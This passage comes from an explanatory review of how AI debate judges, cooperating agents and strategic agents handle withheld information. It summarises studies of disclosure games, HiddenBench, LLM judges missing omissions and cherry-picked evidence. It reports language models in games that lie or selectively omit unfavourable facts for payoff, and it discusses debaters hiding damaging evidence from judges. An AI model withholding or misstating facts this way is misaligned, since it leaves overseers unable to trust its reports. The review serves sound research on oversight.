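With no opponent, the supporter discloses all its favourable evidence, including partial evidence. If it stayed silent, the judge would assign the claim a 31% probability. Partial evidence raises that to 70%, and the 39-point gain outweighs the downside of disclosing.

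Suppose there is also an opponent with its own evidence, which it would disclose only if it were conclusive against the claim. A supporter with partial evidence thinks the claim is probably true, so it expects the opponent to have nothing conclusive. The opponent's silence will then raise the judge's belief somewhat without the supporter incurring the penalty for disclosure. On average, disclosing the partial evidence now gains just under 36 points, too few to offset the penalty, so the supporter withholds it. The opponent reasons in the same way, and the judge hears only conclusive evidence from either side.

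Kartik and colleagues score the judge by the average squared error of its belief, where a judge with no evidence would score 0.25 and a perfect one 0. The error is 0.1864 with the supporter alone and 0.19 with both parties, a tiny difference that still shows an opponent doesn't always help.

Lowering the cost of disclosure doesn't always help either. If the cost rises from 36 points to 38, there is an equilibrium in which the opponent discloses nothing because the cost is too high, the supporter goes back to disclosing partial evidence, and the judge does as well as with the supporter alone.

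The effect reverses if *hiding* evidence costs money, as it did when US regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Each party then discloses more because the other is there, and the judge always gains from an additional party. If neither disclosing nor hiding evidence costs anything, parties with separate evidence disclose exactly as much as they would alone, and the judge benefits from hearing both.

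### A laboratory test

*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) tested unravelling with 173 people at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender received a whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, so receivers should take silence to mean 1.

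In a second version, each receiver faced two senders with separate numbers, guessed both numbers, and chose a preferred sender. The computer then paid only one sender, picking the preferred one 75% of the time.

| Sender's number | Revealed with one sender | Revealed with two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

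Unravelling began as predicted but stopped early, because most senders with a 2 did not disclose it. Competition brought unravelling closer to completion, significantly increasing disclosure of the numbers 2, 3 and 4.

The receivers were too optimistic about hidden numbers, and their guesses did not differ significantly when a revealed number appeared beside the blank. They still earned more with two senders because they had to guess less often.

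A receiver who assumed the worst and always guessed 1 would have been too pessimistic, because the hidden numbers averaged 1.85 with one sender and 1.62 with two. How sceptical a judge should be depends on how senders behave. Sheth's receivers underestimated how often senders revealed middling and high numbers, so they thought a silent sender might well be hiding a good one.

Other experiments had mixed results. Sheth describes a 1989 auction study in which buyers did learn to assume the worst during the experiment. In another, from 2017, competition made sellers disclose more, but buyers did not adjust their bids for selective disclosure and were no better off.

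Sheth's senders competed for the receiver's favour, and each had a number that the other could not reveal. The experiment therefore supports the idea that competition increases disclosure, but it doesn't test what happens when an opponent holds the same evidence.

### Do the conditions hold in judged debate?

The argument that an opponent brings out withheld information depends first on the evidence being checkable. Khan and colleagues' debates about stories came close to meeting this condition, because a program verified the quotes. Both debaters had also read the whole story, so either could quote a passage that the other had left out. When two copies of a model argue from memory, they know much the same facts, but the judge may have no way to check what they say. Results about disclosure games then no longer apply, because a debater can invent facts as well as hide them.

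Debaters don't always have the same evidence. If they search the web separately, they may find different documents. If one agent ran an experiment ten times and reports only the three successful runs, an opponent who never saw the other seven can't reveal them. A developer could fix this by giving both debaters the full record of the experiment, which would probably help more than another round of argument.

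Searching for evidence takes effort too, and debaters may do less of it if they expect others to do it. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, an earlier paper by Kartik, Lee and Suen, studies experts who must spend resources to acquire evidence that they can hide. Under its assumptions, each expert acquires less when the others acquire more. A judge may therefore prefer to consult one biased expert, even when others with the opposite bias are available.

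In a judged debate, one side's win is the other's loss. This conflict can expose evidence that favours one answer over the other, but it gives the debaters little reason to reveal that both answers are wrong. Suppose one debater argues that a law took effect in March and the other says June, and both have read that a court struck it down before either date. That fact undermines both answers, so neither debater gains by mentioning it. Letting the judge reject both answers helps only if a debater also gains from that verdict.

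Holland and colleagues point out that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the judge is led to believe. Debaters may also share an interest in those other beliefs.

A word limit can discourage disclosure, because each fact a debater includes leaves less room for others. Debaters may therefore focus on their strongest points and omit weaker evidence that the judge could have used. The limit also makes it harder for the judge to tell whether a debater left out a fact because it was damaging or because it did not fit. Penalising a debater for hiding an important fact that its opponent later reveals might encourage both sides to disclose more.

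If the opponent lacks the evidence, the judge has to draw conclusions from the agent's silence, which is difficult without knowing what evidence should exist. The judge can make this easier by asking a specific question, such as how many times the agent ran the experiment. Avoiding that question is more suspicious than never having mentioned the number of runs. The next section covers experiments on whether model judges notice such gaps.

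## Withheld information in practice

The sellers in disclosure games hide facts because they gain by it. Cooperating agents with nothing to gain can also leave out a fact that would change the group's answer, because no agent realises that the others don't know it. The two failures need different remedies. Telling cooperating agents to share more may help, but an agent with something to hide has a reason to follow that instruction as narrowly as possible.

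### Facts that only one agent knows

Psychologists study the first failure with the *hidden-profile task*, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Every member of a group receives the same facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also receives facts that nobody else has, and only these unshared facts, put together, point to the right option. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

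*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives an example in which four agents must choose among three evacuation destinations: West City, East Town and North Hill. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. They also know that North Hill offers only a school with no privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails.

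Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. No single fact settles the matter, so an agent may not think its own is worth mentioning.

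Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks in which each agent starts with only some of the facts. GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the tasks, and the researchers wrote three and adapted five from studies of people. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents, before any discussion, answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share.

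Across 15 models, groups that discussed the divided facts were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best groups, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while a single agent running the same model with all the facts reached 98.1%. Groups running GPT-5 Nano were no more accurate after the discussion than before it. On the three tasks the researchers wrote, human groups were right 38.5% of the time, while people with all the facts were right 60.4% of the time.

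The 30.1% measures how well groups of models perform when the facts shared by the whole group are misleading, as they are in every task. It is not an estimate of how often groups fail in general.

### Why the facts stay hidden

A group could fail because its agents don't share their facts or because they can't combine them. Li and colleagues separated these causes on 18 of the tasks by changing how the facts reached the group.

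| Form of the exchange | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The main problem was that agents didn't mention the facts only they had. Once a fact was in the transcript, the agents could nearly always use it. Groups running weaker models often agreed on the favourite before anyone had brought up the unshared facts. Better groups pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

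In the structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. This is a promising remedy because the program doesn't need to identify which facts are missing.

The real gain is probably smaller than the table shows, though. Over all 65 tasks, ordinary discussion scored about 34% with GPT-4.1 and 55% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, far more than on these 18. Asking for a reason against the leading option also suits tasks designed so that the early favourite is wrong, but it might do harm where the favourite is right.

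Instructions alone helped less. On the three tasks the researchers wrote, GPT-4.1 groups scored 23.3% by default, 36.7% when the prompt said that agents might have different information, and 46.7% when it told them to share everything. Assigning one of the four agents to disagree did not reliably help, since it raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Adding agents may make the problem worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But the groups of seven worked on only five tasks, and groups of six improved more than groups of five.

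### When leaving something out is safer than lying

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies agents with a reason to withhold information. In its game, a sender might be selling a used car or making an insurance claim. The sender knows 12 or 24 attributes of the car or claim. Half of them can be checked, but the receiver can make only a few checks, and each one lowers its payoff. The receiver then estimates every attribute, and the sender gains if some of those estimates are too high. Stating an attribute lowers the sender's payoff slightly, while omitting one does not, and the sender is penalized if a check exposes a lie.

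Five models played both roles. With 12 attributes, Grok 4.1 Fast left out 8% of them, weighted by importance to the sender, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini left out 52%. With 24 attributes, every model left out at least half. Not all of this was selective disclosure, because the measure counts good and bad attributes alike, and even an honest sender could save money by being brief. Leaving out the most didn't ensure a high payoff, since Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest average of the five senders.

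Mahmud and colleagues provide clearer evidence by comparing different rules, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender lied much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything the sender disclosed, the sender largely stopped lying about checkable facts and left more out instead. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate with these automatic checks. Reliable checks therefore help, even though they turn some lies into omissions that the receiver must interpret.

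In disclosure games, withheld attributes are often unfavorable, but in the games with 24 attributes, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini assumed that the missing attributes were about average. The measure can't show whether this was a mistake because it doesn't capture how bad those attributes really were.

Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve Grok as a receiver by telling it which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how many checks they had used. This raised its payoff by 0.8% in the smaller games and 6.5% in the larger ones, mainly because it spent less on checking, but it isn't a remedy for omission.

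### Traders who say little

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a given event happens, so the price works as a shared estimate of the event's probability. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had three agents trade on whether a company would reach a profit target. In the easiest version, each agent knew whether sales had been strong in one of three countries, and the company reached its target if sales had been strong in at least two. Some markets allowed public comments. Some prompts told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round, and others told them to be strategic and maximise it over all rounds.

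In 1,772 markets with eight models, neither the strategic prompt nor the comments significantly affected how close the final price came to the truth. The strategic prompt didn't change how much the agents revealed either. They seemed to hold back whichever prompt they had. Galanis reports that they "hoard information" in 99% of markets, based on comparing the length of an agent's public comment with that of its private reasoning. But a short comment can still reveal everything the agent knows.

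The timing of the agents' disclosures looks more like habit than planning. Agents were more open in rounds three, six and nine, even in markets that lasted nine rounds, where rounds three and six had no special importance. They were no more open on their own last turn, when honesty could not have hurt them.

Keeping quiet also matters less in a market than in a debate, because trades reveal information. If an agent buys at a high price, the others can infer that it has good news. In theory, the price in these markets reaches the true value whatever the agents say. The lack of an effect could therefore mean that the agents traded as the theory predicts or, as Galanis thinks more likely, that they couldn't plan ahead.

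The language models had trouble drawing inferences from one another's trades. In the hardest version of the task, the market probability of the right outcome was typically only about 50%. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the earlier models on the three easier versions but not on the hardest one.

### Revealing too much

Models can also give away information they are supposed to keep secret. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had models play the board game The Chameleon. Three of the four players know which of 16 words is the secret one. The fourth, the chameleon, sees only the list, and the others don't know who it is. Each player gives a one-word clue, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If the chameleon is caught, it can still win by guessing the word. Players who know the word must therefore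 give clues that show each other they know it without revealing it to the chameleon.

In 100 games among copies of GPT-5, the players caught the chameleon 64% of the time but never won, because the chameleon guessed the word every time. They would have won about 23% of games by giving meaningless clues and always accusing the first player. That accusation would be right a quarter of the time, and the chameleon would then guess wrongly 15 times out of 16. With GPT-4.1, the chameleon could guess the word from the first clue alone about 85% of the time.

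Instructing the models to be cryptic raised the win rate only from 6% to 7% with Llama 3.1 70B and from 11% to 13% with Qwen3 32B. When Karabag and colleagues instead shifted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with revealing less, the win rate rose to 11% with Llama and 18% with Qwen. The models could apparently conceal more than they did when only instructed to.

The players in this game said too much, unlike the groups in HiddenBench, which didn't share enough. This may be because the game requires every player to give a clue about the secret, while a HiddenBench agent first has to notice that its fact is worth mentioning. In both cases, the models seem to misjudge what others know or can work out.

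The Chameleon results offer little reassurance about judged debate, because a debater can leave out a damaging fact, which is easier than hinting at a secret without revealing it.

### Judges who miss what isn't there

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judge notices omissions without help, using transcripts of medical consultations and the notes that summarise them. They made pairs of notes that differed in one respect, with the flawed note either missing a fact from the transcript or containing an added or altered one. The judge read the transcript and scored each note. The measure was the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

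Eight versions of the judge, all running on the same GPT model, scored 0.792 to 0.944 on added or altered content but only 0.500 to 0.634 on omissions. One version that had to say whether the note was accurate and complete rejected only 40% of the notes with omissions, and it also rejected 32% of the notes with nothing wrong. Two of the versions showed the same pattern on a Gemini model.

Fox and colleagues call this *omission blindness*. They argue that the judge can compare a false statement with the transcript but has nothing to compare when a fact is missing. People may not have the same weakness. In an earlier study they cite, doctors reviewing messages drafted by AI caught only a quarter to a third of the errors, but they caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

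Better wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation didn't make the judges usable. The judges improved when a program first listed the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then had the judge check whether the note contained each one. This method scored 0.786 on a held-out set of notes. An ordinary judge scored 0.570 on the same notes, or 0.634 when it received a similar list but gave one overall score. Most of the gain came from checking each fact separately.

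Even the better methods missed most omissions. When the program flagged a note only if a critical fact was missing, it caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same list-and-check procedure and more room to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

### Judges who see both sides and choose one

Giving the judge the missing evidence may not be enough either. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges claims together with the evidence for and against them. The judges could call a claim supported, refuted or conflicting, or say that there wasn't enough evidence. The benchmark's label for 150 of the claims was "conflicting", but a panel of three models called 18.7% of these either supported or refuted, and four newer judges did so for 21.3% to 48.0%. The prompt had explained the "conflicting" label in detail and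 given three examples of it.

Two of the newer judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, could often identify conflicting evidence. When Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, they answered yes and quoted both sides for nearly two-thirds of the claims on which they had earlier ruled one way.

Having the judge list the evidence on each side before its verdict helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side on 18.0% of the conflicting claims, down from 29.3%, but it also called 20% of the one-sided claims conflicting, up from 9%. The open model gpt-oss-120b reduced its rate of one-sided rulings on conflicting claims from 48.3% to 38.9% without that drawback, and Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

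The benchmark's labels are open to dispute. Two reviewers independently labelled 20 of the claims, and there was no claim for which both said the judge should preserve the conflict. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of the evidence.

Neither Fox and colleagues nor Xu tested debates, but their results suggest how judges might behave in them. Fox and colleagues' judges overlooked gaps even with the full transcript, so a judge who sees only the debaters' messages will probably do no better alone. An opponent can help by naming the missing fact, which gives the judge a claim to check. Xu's result suggests that the judge may still give that fact too little weight, especially if the judge must rule for one side or the other.

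### Remedies, tested and proposed

For cooperating agents, the simplest remedy is to give every agent all the facts. If that is impractical, the program can attach each agent's facts to its first message, which worked very well in HiddenBench. This is easy when each agent has a short list of facts but harder when it has read hundreds of pages. In that case, the structured exchange is the best-supported alternative.

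There is less evidence on forced disclosure between opposed agents. One proposal is to require each debater to list the evidence against its own case. HiddenBench tested forced disclosure only among agents that had no reason to withhold information, and Xu had the judge make the list, not an advocate. A debater trying to win could meet the requirement by listing a few trivial weaknesses. To enforce the rule, someone would need to check the list against a record of what the debater had read.

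Having the judge ask questions is also a proposal, with indirect support from Fox and colleagues. Their results suggest that a specific question such as "How many patients dropped out of the trial?" will work better than "Is anything missing?" A judge who doesn't know the subject may not know what to ask, but another agent could draft the questions from the sources before reading either side's argument.

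Khan and colleagues' debates about stories provide somewhat better support for shared access to the sources. But those experiments didn't compare debaters who shared a source with debaters who each had only part of it, so they don't show how much sharing contributed.

The last proposal is to reward an opponent for exposing omissions. None of the six studies in this section tried it, and its effect would depend on which omissions earned the reward. Any short argument leaves out a great deal, so a critic rewarded for every omission it found would probably learn to quibble, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did. When Fox and colleagues' program also flagged notes that lacked less important facts, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but wrongly flagged 35.7% of the complete ones.

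A better rule might reward the opponent only if the missing fact changes the verdict. The program could test this by having two fresh copies of the judge rule on the same debate, one with the fact and one without it. Even with repeated runs, the test would miss facts that should have changed the verdict but didn't.
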